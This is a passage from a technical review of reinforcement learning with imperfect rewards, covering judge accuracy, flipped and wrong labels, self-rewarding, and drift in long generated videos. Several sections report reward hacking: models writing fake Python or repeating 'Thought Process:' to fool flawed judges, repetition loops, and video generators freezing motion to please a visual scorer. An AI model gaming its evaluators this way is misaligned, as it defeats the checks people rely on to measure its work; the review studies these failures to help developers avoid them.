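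The rate of random error depends only on whether an output is good or bad. For example, a judge that rejects one good picture in five, whatever the picture shows, makes random errors. The rate of systematic error also depends on some feature of the prompt or the output, such as saturated colour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rates change during training, while random error rates stay the same.

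Generator-dependent error arises when the generator's own behaviour helps set the score. Suppose a language model answers a question eight times and its most common answer counts as correct. The reward is then wrong whenever that answer is wrong.

### Why the sign of J sets the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random error in a framework they call RLVεR. Every output is either good or bad, and the judge either accepts it (score 1) or rejects it (score 0). Let a be the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and b the share of bad outputs it accepts. Then

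J = a − b

A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that ignores the output has J = 0, however many outputs it accepts.

Let p be the chance that the generator produces a bad output. Its average score is q = a·(1 − p) + b·p, which equals a − J·p, and the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages are

good output: (a − q)/σ = J·p/σ

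bad output: (b − q)/σ = −J·(1 − p)/σ

To see how these advantages change the generator, write p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number the training can adjust. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a bad output at the rate 1 − p and decreases that of a good one at the rate p. The update multiplies each rate by the advantage and averages over outputs:

p·(1 − p)·[ −J·(1 − p)/σ ] + (1 − p)·(−p)·[ J·p/σ ] = −p(1 − p)·J/σ

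A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, the change in p per step is therefore

−η·(J/σ)·[ p(1 − p) ]²

Everything here except J is positive as long as the generator produces some good outputs and some bad ones. So bad outputs become rarer if J is positive, become more common if J is negative, and show no trend if J is zero.

Rad and colleagues extend the calculation to many types of good and bad output, and the sign of J still determines the direction. The extended calculation also predicts that the good answer a model gives most often at the start will crowd out the other good answers. That would help explain the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues saw a model drop one of two equally rewarded answers.

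### Three judges

The formula gives the speed of learning relative to a perfect judge, which depends on how many of the generator's outputs are already good:

| Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | J | Relative speed, half of outputs good | Relative speed, 1 in 20 good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 85% | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

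The first judge wrongly accepts most bad outputs, but the generator still learns from it, at about a fifth of the normal speed. On hard prompts, where only one output in twenty is good, learning is eleven times slower than with a perfect judge. The second judge gives no usable signal. The third accepts as many good outputs as the first, but training with it slowly makes the generator worse.

Real judges of mathematics tend to have a higher J than these. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

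Rad and colleagues claim that, when J is positive, random error changes only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up. This no longer holds with a KL penalty. Under the formula for the best generator given earlier, the odds of a good output over a bad one are the original odds multiplied by e^(J/β). With even odds at the start and β = 0.1, a perfect judge leads to 22,000 good outputs for every bad one. The first judge in the table leads to only 7.4, so 12% of outputs stay bad however long training continues. The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but Rad and colleagues include it and also find an end point that depends on J.

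### A test on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran the programs to check whether they were correct, randomly flipped some of the verdicts, and trained for 1,410 steps with no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| Good programs accepted | Bad programs accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
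|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J in every row. Of the two judges with a J of 0.3, the lenient one, which wrongly accepted bad programs, gave worse results. The formula can explain the difference. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one, because accepting so many bad programs increases σ, the spread of scores that GRPO divides by.

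The last row is harder to explain. With J only slightly below zero, the formula predicts that the model will at first get worse about an eighth as fast as it improved under the strict judge, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing J down further. The runs also stopped too early to confirm that imperfect judges eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

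### Learning with 40% of rewards reversed

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they reversed the reward for every answer, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0.

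With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as for the first judge in the table. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no reversals. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as a failure to learn, which is more accurate than Lv and colleagues' term, "collapse".

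J doesn't fully explain when training collapses, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions, which leaves J at 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning, since it also did poorly with correct rewards. They suggest that a wrong answer from a capable model often contains sound reasoning worth reinforcing.

To test that idea, they rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model's reasoning grew longer and it ran out of space before giving an answer. This result supports their explanation but weakens the case that training tolerates errors in the reward. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce nearly the whole gain, a model can reach 72% without learning much from the 60% of its rewards that were correct.

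Other results on Qwen models raise the same doubt. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that such gains don't carry over to Llama or OLMo, two other families of language model. Memorisation is one suspected cause, because the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the question matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model.

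### Whole groups or single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO and randomly reversed the test results of whole groups of programs. Without these errors, the average validation score late in training was 0.890. The score was within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The losses could be larger than measured, because the study used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

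Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is the correct one multiplied by (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f, which is again J. If f is 40%, about 60 groups in 100 push the model the right way and 40 push it the wrong way.

Lv and colleagues argue that reversing the rewards of single answers only slows training and has little effect on final performance. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues found that, at a reversal rate of 10%, reversing the rewards of single programs gave a lower best score (0.864) than reversing those of whole groups (0.891). The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs, but a second model showed the same pattern.

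A group of eight wrong answers suggests why. All eight should score 0, so every advantage should be zero. If all eight rewards are reversed, every score is 1 and the advantages are still zero. If only one reward is reversed, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65. Errors on single outputs can therefore create a strong signal where there should be none. These errors still average out over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

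### Labels that are wrong every time

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by contrast, found no safe level of wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, replacing a varying share of the correct answers in the answer key with wrong ones the model had produced. With 10% wrong labels, average accuracy on the test sets was 1.5 points lower than with correct labels, and the gap grew with the share of wrong labels, reaching 9.8 points at 100%. The 1.5-point drop could be chance, but the steady decline is harder to attribute to chance.

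Zhu and Kang first checked that the labels meant to be incorrect really were. An earlier study had reported large gains from training on the same set, but when they checked 20 of its answers by hand, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the set. Training on the remaining labels worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format.

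This correction undermines studies that used the contaminated labels, but not the one by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards directly. Zhu and Kang object that those reversals were random, whereas a real checker with a wrong label for a question gives the same wrong rewards each time the question comes up.

The difference shows up in J for a single question, which can be negative even when J is positive on average over the dataset. Suppose 40% of the model's attempts are right, 30% give one particular wrong answer, and the label is that wrong answer. The checker accepts none of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5 for this question. Because the label came from the model's own mistakes, the model already tends to produce it. Zhu and Kang found that average training rewards were 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones.

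The losses are closer in size than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points when they reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. With 50% wrong labels, the special algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. Whether training that loses this much counts as noise-tolerant depends partly on how much accuracy a developer is willing to lose.

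Label errors in real datasets can do at least as much damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 62% needed correction. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave 5.7 to 12.1 points higher accuracy than training on the originals.

One result doesn't fit the theory. When the labels were random integers, the model's answers almost never matched them, so J was close to zero and accuracy should have stayed about the same, but it dropped to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

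### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A flaw in the judge can affect every question, whereas a wrong label affects only one. Egashira and colleagues added such flaws to a correct checker of arithmetic answers. One version accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. According to *Checking the Checkers*, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it and mostly continued to calculate properly, so accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

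Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome by averaging the advantages that a correct checker would have given to all responses containing the trigger. For common triggers, a negative average tended to lead to collapse and a positive one to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to become rarer because the rewards for correct answers didn't reinforce them, and so they didn't affect training.

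A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. When one flawed checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, accuracy levelled off during training. Another accepted near misses on only one side. It made fewer errors at the start, but training on it gave worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model's answers in that direction.

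Wrong rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected every response in English, even correct ones, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. The other model kept using English but filled its responses with repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

The worst exploits produce text that contains no answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained against a language-model judge that tended to accept responses with a promising opening. By the end of the run, 94.26% of the model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The judge caused these failures, which are text equivalents of noise collapse.

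Occasional access to a correct checker helps somewhat. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

### When the generator grades itself

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that a language model derives from its own answers. If eight attempts at a question include five that agree on a wrong answer, two that are right and one that gives a different wrong answer, a majority vote rewards the five and rejects the other three. Seven of the eight rewards are then wrong. The vote rewards none of the right answers and five of the six wrong ones, so J is 0 − 5/6, or about −0.83. On a question where the majority is right,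 J is 1.

They then altered correct rewards in a controlled way to test three properties of such errors separately, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and arithmetic problems. More error of any kind slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding incorrect answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened whatever the model was already doing, which helped when the majority answer was right and did extra damage when it was wrong.

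Making the reward proportional to an answer's share of the votes reduces the average error in the example from 0.88 to 0.59. Pooling the votes of several models can also help, but only if the models make different mistakes. When Tan and colleagues pooled votes this way, performance was 6.2% higher than with the best existing self-rewarding method and within 3.6% of training on correct answers.

Without such a correction, self-rewarding can also produce meaningless text. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), one model trained on its own certainty repeated the word "Understanding" until it reached the length limit, and another did the same with "Simplify the next fraction". A model can assign very high probability to the next word in a loop, so a reward for certainty can favor repetition.

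### Continuous scores

All these results come from language models, mostly with pass-or-fail rewards. An image reward model instead gives each picture a number, so J has no direct meaning. The quantity that matters is then the covariance between score and true quality within a group, which is positive if images that score above the group's average also tend to be better than average. For a pass-or-fail reward, this covariance is p(1 − p)·J, so it has the same sign as J.

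Random error in a continuous score makes this relationship weaker but doesn't reverse it. If true quality varies within a group with standard deviation s, and independent random error has standard deviation e, the correlation between score and quality is

s / √(s² + e²)

When image quality within a group and the reward model's independent error both have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.71. If the generator improves until the standard deviation of quality is only 0.01, the correlation drops to 0.20, although the reward model is as accurate as before. A pass-or-fail judge that accepts every image in a group produces no update, but a continuous score nearly always produces one, because GRPO scales up the remaining score differences, which by then are mostly error.

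Tolerance of reward error seems to extend to the continuous scores of learned reward models, within limits that depend on the model being trained. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions, using reward models that picked the more helpful of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model had a net lead of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% reward model, but it clearly beat the one trained with the 65% reward model. A smaller model collapsed when trained on ordinary reward models.

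A single image score also covers many aspects of quality, and its J can differ between them. The artifact test by Hong and colleagues, which paired each clean image with one containing broken objects, gives an estimate for artifacts. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring image an advantage of +1 and the other −1, or zero to both if they tie. The clean image's average advantage is therefore the share of pairs in which it scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. This is 0.60 for ArtifactReward, 0.07 for HPS and −0.17 for the Aesthetic Score. The HPS figure is indistinguishable from zero, so training on HPS can't be expected to teach a generator to avoid broken objects, even if it teaches colour well.

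### Errors shared across a group

GRPO cancels an error that shifts every score in a group equally. Errors that reverse the ranking remain, but Plesner and colleagues show that sharing them across a group needn't change the expected direction of learning.

Suppose the judge that accepts 80% of good images and 60% of bad ones makes one decision for all the good images in a group and another for all the bad ones. In 32% of mixed groups, it accepts the good images and rejects the bad. In 12% it does the reverse, and in the other 56% it treats all the images alike, so those groups have no effect. The difference between 32% and 12% is 0.20, which is J.

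This result assumes that the judge's errors are random and independent. A reward model's bias toward saturated colour has the same direction for every prompt, so averaging over more groups doesn't remove it. The same is true of leftover noise if it always lowers the scores of smooth skies more than those of textured walls. A reward model with a positive J can still have such a bias. A positive J means that good images become more common relative to bad ones, but an irrelevant feature can grow at the same time. For example, a generator can get better at composition while its images become more garish.

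### A generator that moves towards the errors

The tolerance results depend most on the assumption that error rates stay constant, which is also the least realistic assumption for image generators. Training changes the images, and the new ones may lie outside the reward model's training data. The first judge in the table can then become the third even if its weights don't change. Suppose the generator learns to give bad images a glossy finish that the judge scores highly. If the share of bad images the judge accepts rises from 60% to 85%, J falls from 0.20 to −0.05 and further training makes the images worse. True quality would rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues found in text.

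When Plesner and colleagues replaced the program tests with a small language model as the judge, the trained model's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the real score peaked at 0.871 and barely declined. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two differ in more than their error rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judge error.

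Egashira and colleagues' work on triggers suggests that errors in an image reward are most dangerous when they favour features the generator can easily produce. A generator can add saturation, gloss or a centred subject to almost any picture, and its early samples already vary in these features, so training can reinforce them from the first update. An error that requires a rare and specific object is less likely to matter, because the generator may never produce that object.

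### Which rewards are usable

Checkers that test for one narrow property are the safest choice when most of their mistakes are rejections of correct outputs. For example, a text reader that sometimes misses legible lettering slows training but doesn't teach the generator to misspell. However, it can only check spelling.

A preference scorer is usable as long as its scores agree with people's judgement of the images the generator currently makes. Accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence of that agreement. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a language model worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge would normally have a J well above zero, so its errors probably weren't random.

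Rewards based on a generator's own votes or confidence need some outside check, unless the generator is already right most of the time. Checking only some of the problems can be enough. In one experiment the synthesis describes, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Developers can estimate J by having people sort a sample of the generator's current images into good and bad, then counting how many of each the reward model scores above a chosen threshold. With 100 images of each kind, the standard error for the first judge is about 0.06, small enough to distinguish its J of 0.20 from zero. Detecting that the third judge is slightly harmful would take about 460 images of each kind. The estimate applies only to the generator that made the images, so developers have to repeat it with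 new images as training changes the generator.

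## How long generated videos degrade, and what reinforcement learning does about it

A long video can degrade as it is generated, even though the generator's weights don't change. Many generators build long videos from short clips, each continuing from the most recent frames, which serve as its history. In ordinary training this history comes from real footage, but in use it comes from the generator's own output, which is never quite as good.

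*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes error accumulation in a generator that predicts what a robot's cameras will show. Suppose the robot is reaching for a bowl, and the first clip shows the rim slightly blurred. The second clip has to continue from that blurred rim, which real footage hardly ever contains, so the generator predicts less accurately and the rim blurs further. The third clip starts from this worse image and adds new errors. Within seconds the bowl becomes a shapeless blob. Papers call the underlying mismatch between real footage and the generator's own output exposure bias.

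### How a small error grows

As a rough model, let a single number e stand for the damage in a clip. The next clip multiplies the damage it inherits by a, and adds a fresh error b of its own:

e_next = a·e + b

Starting from a perfect history, the damage after n clips is b·(a^n − 1)/(a − 1), or simply n·b if a is 1. With a fresh error of 0.01 per clip:

| Multiplier a | After 1 clip | After 5 clips | After 10 clips | After 16 clips |
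|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The three generators are identical after one clip, so a short test can't show how they differ. When a is below 1, the damage levels off at b/(1 − a), however long the video gets. When a is 1.3, even halving the fresh error delays any given level of damage by less than three clips. Making each clip more accurate therefore helps much less than making the generator tolerate a flawed history. Bardhan and colleagues argue that more training on real footage can't teach this tolerance, because real footage contains no flawed histories.

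In real generators, the multiplier probably rises as the history becomes less like the training data. The damage also can't grow forever, because a frame of pure noise can hardly get worse.

### Training on imperfect history

In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) observed both explosive and level behaviour without using reinforcement learning. MIRA is a world model, a video generator that responds to a user's actions as it runs. It simulates Rocket League, a football game played with cars. They compared two ways of training a billion-parameter version. Teacher forcing trains the model to predict the next frame from clean past frames. Diffusion forcing adds a different random amount of noise to each frame of a training clip, so the model learns to continue from past frames that range from clean to almost unrecognisable.

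They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real frames and is lower when they match better. After four seconds, the length of the training clips, the distance was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with diffusion forcing. Over five minutes, quality got sharply worse with teacher forcing, and the distance stayed about ten times higher than with diffusion forcing, where it barely changed. In the recurrence, diffusion forcing seems to have reduced the multiplier to below 1. Part of the early gap may exist because teacher forcing trains on one frame per clip and diffusion forcing trains on all of them. That difference could explain a smaller fresh error, but it is unlikely to explain five minutes of stable quality.

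How much a video degrades also depends on the compressed representation in which the model predicts. Hu and colleagues built theirs on DINOv3, a network pretrained to extract visual features from images. When they trained the representation from scratch instead, quality drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes, although the new representation reproduced individual real frames more accurately. They think similar scenes have similar codes in the pretrained representation, so a slightly wrong prediction still describes a valid scene.

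### Adding noise to past frames

Developers of such models often add a little noise to the past frames while generating. This probably works by hiding small flaws, and a model trained with diffusion forcing has already learned to continue from noisy frames. Hu and colleagues tried noise with a standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 on videos of up to 12 seconds. The noise made almost no difference with either the pretrained representation or the one trained from scratch. With a third representation, trained from scratch to imitate DINOv3, quality collapsed when the past frames were clean, and a small amount of noise prevented the collapse.

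The default noise is 0.2, which doesn't harm the stable versions. But it doesn't always prevent drift. The from-scratch version apparently used this default and still drifted the most over five minutes.

The full MIRA model has five billion parameters and generates four players' views at once. Hu and colleagues have seen it run for hours without collapsing, but it occasionally produces visual noise. This tends to happen when a player does something absent from the training data, such as sitting still inside a goal. That player's view gradually becomes inconsistent with the other three and degrades into noise, then recovers within moments. When the researchers deliberately triggered the fault, all four views turned to noise. The model then switched to a goal replay, reset the cars for the next kickoff and continued the match.

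The simple recurrence can't describe this, because the damage shrinks after it has become severe. It probably helps that the model generates only one game with three arenas, so it has few places to return to. A generator of arbitrary scenes might also recover a clean picture, but only by generating a new scene.

### Scoring clips against real footage

Noised training frames only imitate the flaws that a generator will meet. Reinforcement learning can use the real ones, because the generator makes its own history during training. Bardhan and colleagues applied this to Ctrl-World, an existing model that takes a robot arm's planned movements and predicts five frames at a time for three cameras. Each training step has four parts:

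1. Start from one real moment and generate between zero and nine clips, each continuing from the last.
2. Freeze this history and generate 16 candidates for the next clip.
3. Compare each candidate with the real recording of the same movement.
4. Using a version of DiffusionNFT, train the model towards the candidates closest to the recording and away from the furthest.

The score is SSIM + PSNR/32 − LPIPS. SSIM measures agreement in local structure, PSNR measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and LPIPS measures how much two pictures differ in a neural network's features. All 16 candidates start with the same damage, so one that restores the bowl's edge scores higher than one that lets the blur spread, and training therefore favours repair.

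On new recordings, the researchers generated 14 clips in a row, or about 11 seconds:

| Camera | PSNR, before and after | SSIM, before and after | LPIPS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | 23.02 → 24.42 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.081 → 0.070 |
| Wrist | 17.80 → 19.39 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.310 → 0.277 |

These measures also made up the reward, but the trained model did better on two other checks as well. Eight raters, who could see the real recording, preferred the trained model's video in 174 of 217 comparisons. The researchers also trained a robot's control program on videos from each model and tested it in 20 real attempts at picking up a block. It completed 67% of the task on average with videos from the trained model, and 56% with videos from the original. The second check is weak evidence because it used only 20 attempts.

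Training slowed the decline, but both models still got worse as the videos got longer. In a control experiment, Bardhan and colleagues trained another copy on its own flawed history but had it reproduce the real next frames, without scores or candidates. In ten-clip videos, its PSNR was 20.17 for the wrist camera and 25.35 for the external ones, compared with 20.40 and 25.52 for reinforcement learning. Those gaps are small next to the gains of 1.4 to 1.6 decibels in the table. The video lengths differ, so the comparison is loose, but most of the improvement probably came from practice on flawed history rather than reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning was much faster, reaching a higher reward after 240 steps than the simpler method did after 2,400.

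Both methods need a recording of what really happened after the same actions. Robot laboratories have plenty of these recordings, but none exist for a user exploring an invented landscape.

### WorldCompass and its two rewards

In *WorldCompass*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained WorldPlay, a world model in which the user steers a camera through invented landscapes with four movement controls and four turning controls, used singly or in combination. WorldPlay generates video in clips of 16 frames, and training covers videos of up to 16 clips, or 256 frames.

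For each update, WorldCompass chooses a target clip, generates the clips before it once, and then generates 16 candidates for the target. If the target is the sixteenth clip, this takes 15 + 16 = 31 clips, whereas 16 complete videos would take 256. Over successive updates, the target moves from the first clip to the sixteenth and then returns to the first. As in the robot study, the candidates share a history, so any difference between their scores comes from the target clip.

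WorldCompass uses two rewards in place of the missing recording. For the action reward, a separate network estimates the camera's path from the finished clip, and the score is the share of movements and turns that match the user's controls. The visual reward is the average HPSv3 score of every fourth frame. WorldCompass normalises each reward within the group, gives the action reward two thirds of the weight, and updates the model with DiffusionNFT on the three best and three worst candidates. It uses no KL penalty because the researchers found that adding one helped little.

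They then tested variants of the method on videos of 381 frames, about half as long again as any in training. "Combined" actions use several controls at once:

| Training | Combined actions: accuracy | Combined actions: HPSv3 | Basic actions: accuracy | Basic actions: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.70% | −0.33 | 64.28% | 1.90 |
| WorldCompass | 54.82% | 0.73 | 76.56% | 3.72 |
| Action reward only | 36.39% | −2.67 | 67.60% | −1.83 |
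| Visual reward only | 11.51% | 1.01 | 35.94% | 4.19 |
| Both rewards, whole videos scored | 12.45% | 0.19 | 58.42% | 2.69 |
| Both rewards, DanceGRPO update | 20.02% | 0.59 | 67.43% | 3.97 |

With the complete method, the model went from mostly ignoring combined controls to mostly following them. According to Wang and colleagues, the remaining errors are largely delays when the user switches controls. A second version of WorldPlay, built on a smaller video generator, improved from 19.58% to 42.92%.

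Training on the action reward alone ruined the picture, which often destabilised training until the model collapsed. Action accuracy was also lower than when training on both rewards. The network that reconstructs the camera's path presumably needs a readable picture, so the action reward eventually falls too when the picture degrades.

Training on the visual reward alone produced attractive videos in which almost nothing moved. HPSv3 scores single frames, so it gives no credit for motion, and a still camera is less likely to reveal something badly drawn. Training on both the visual and action rewards removes the incentive for stillness. Suppose a nearly still candidate is 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average on the visual reward and 1 below on the action reward. Its combined advantage is 1.5/3 − 2/3 = −0.17, so training pushes the model slightly away from it.

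Scoring whole videos gives a weak signal about any single clip. If the model's success at following the controls varied independently across 16 clips, the correlation between one clip's success and the video's average would be 1/√16 = 0.25. That would explain slow learning, but not why accuracy on combined actions fell below the untrained model's. A possible reason is that picture quality tends to be similar throughout a video, so a single score measures that quality fairly well. Whole-video scoring would then train the model mainly on appearance, and the results would be closer to those of the visual reward alone.

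DanceGRPO failed to improve combined actions because the candidates in each group had nearly the same camera motion, so the action reward gave little basis for preferring one over another. It starts all candidates from the same noise and adds random noise during sampling, which changed the scenery but hardly changed how the camera moved.

### Why drift gets past these rewards

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that WorldCompass has no reward that penalizes drift, because they knew of no reliable measure of a long video's loss of quality or of the model's spatial memory. Large-scale reinforcement learning on long videos therefore still causes cumulative damage. As a precaution, they train for few iterations at a low learning rate.

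The problem arises partly because all the candidates for a clip share the same history. If the first ten clips have made the scene too dark, all 16 candidates for the eleventh start from that dark scene. The darkness lowers their scores about equally, so it has little effect on the update. A candidate that restores the right brightness gains only if HPSv3 happens to score it higher, since neither reward compares the clip with the start of the video. In the robot study, the recording provides that comparison.

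Clip-by-clip training could even create drift. Suppose the visual reward slightly favours strong colour, and the model learns to make each clip 2% more saturated than its history. Nobody would notice this in one clip, but after 16 clips the colour would be 1.02^16 = 1.37 times as strong. In an image generator, the same bias would apply only once per picture, so it wouldn't compound. Wang and colleagues also consider world models more prone to reward hacking because of error accumulation, although they don't describe this mechanism.

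Their own tests can't show how much drift remains. For basic actions, the untrained model's average HPSv3 score was 1.96 on videos of 125 frames, 1.91 at 253 frames and 1.90 at 381. Either its picture quality barely declines in longer videos, or HPSv3 doesn't detect the decline. Averaging over all frames would also dilute any damage near the end.

### Leaving drift to an earlier stage

*DreamX-World 1.0* (DreamX Team, 2026) addresses drift before reinforcement learning begins. A slow generator that processes a whole video at once teaches a fast student that works clip by clip. The student generates long videos from its own earlier output, and training pulls short stretches of them towards what the teacher would produce. The team credits this stage with reducing drift in style and colour. But the student takes very few denoising steps, which weakens its picture quality and camera control.

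Reinforcement learning then restores what the student lost. The model generates long videos, and two reward models score short clips from these videos for camera accuracy and visual quality. The team found that strong updates made training highly unstable, so it used gradual updates and a KL penalty to avoid an early collapse. The published benchmark scores are for the finished model, so they don't separate the effects of the two stages.

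Those scores show how poorly common quality measures track degradation in long videos. Between 5-second and 30-second videos, the model's imaging quality fell only from 66.75 to 64.11, while its artifact score fell from 73.75 to 17.00. For the artifact score, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro checks for defects such as duplicated limbs and vanishing objects.

Length alone might produce this fall, even without the severe accumulation of errors it suggests. The team describes grading each sampled frame as pass or fail. If a single defect fails the whole video, a 30-second video has six times as many chances to fail as a 5-second one. At a constant defect rate, the 5-second pass rate of 73.75% would drop to 0.7375^6, or 16%, almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation for a competing model, HY-WorldPlay 1.5, predicts 14%, and its reported score is 14.00. If this explanation is right,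 the last five seconds needn't be worse than the first five. Camera control, which fell from 73.75 to 62.03, is better evidence of decline with length.

### Better clips, much the same decline

*Astrolabe* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to three fast generators of the same general kind, Self-Forcing, LongLive and Causal Forcing. The procedure resembles that of WorldCompass. It generates 24 candidates for one clip from a shared history, which the update treats as fixed. The rewards cover visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt.

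When they trained Causal Forcing on visual quality alone, its videos also collapsed into static frames. Its HPSv3 score rose from 9.48 to 10.92, while its motion score fell from 1.69 to 1.58. Training on all three rewards together gave scores of 10.84 and 1.80, which preserved motion and kept almost all of the visual gain. Scoring whole videos again worked less well than scoring clips, with an HPSv3 score of 10.21, though this time it still beat the untrained generator. In a separate test, a weighting term in the update rule made predictions grow without limit after about 50 steps.

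The visual reward averages HPSv3 over only the best 30% of a clip's frames, so that brief motion blur doesn't count against a good clip. This also means that damage confined to the other 70% doesn't lower the reward.

Astrolabe improved 30-second videos from all three generators, raising their totals on VBench-Long, a version of VBench for long videos, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. A test on one-minute videos allows a closer look at drift. The prompt changed every ten seconds, and Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each ten-second stretch matched its own prompt:

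| Generator | Original, first 10 s | Original, last 10 s | Trained, first 10 s | Trained, last 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 26.24 | 21.07 | 26.42 | 21.50 |
| LongLive | 26.63 | 24.11 | 26.80 | 24.6 |
| Causal Forcing | 26.45 | 22.45 | 26.58 | 22.9 |

Reinforcement learning slightly raised the CLIP scores at the start and end of the minute, but reduced the drop between them by only 5% to 13%. The choice of generator made far more difference. LongLive, the only one of the three designed for long videos, lost about half as much as Self-Forcing, with or without reinforcement learning. CLIP measures how well a video matches its prompt, so these scores are weak evidence of picture quality. On HPSv3, the trained generators lost slightly more between short and 30-second videos than the originals did, but the two lengths used different prompts.

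### An action reward that notices artifacts

Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, also trained on an action reward alone, but the visual quality of their videos improved. They applied their method, RLIR, to two world models of Minecraft. A separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, infers from the generated video which keys the player pressed, and the reward is the share of frames for which it infers the keys correctly. After GRPO training, action-following improved by 5% to 10% and measures of visual quality by up to 10%.

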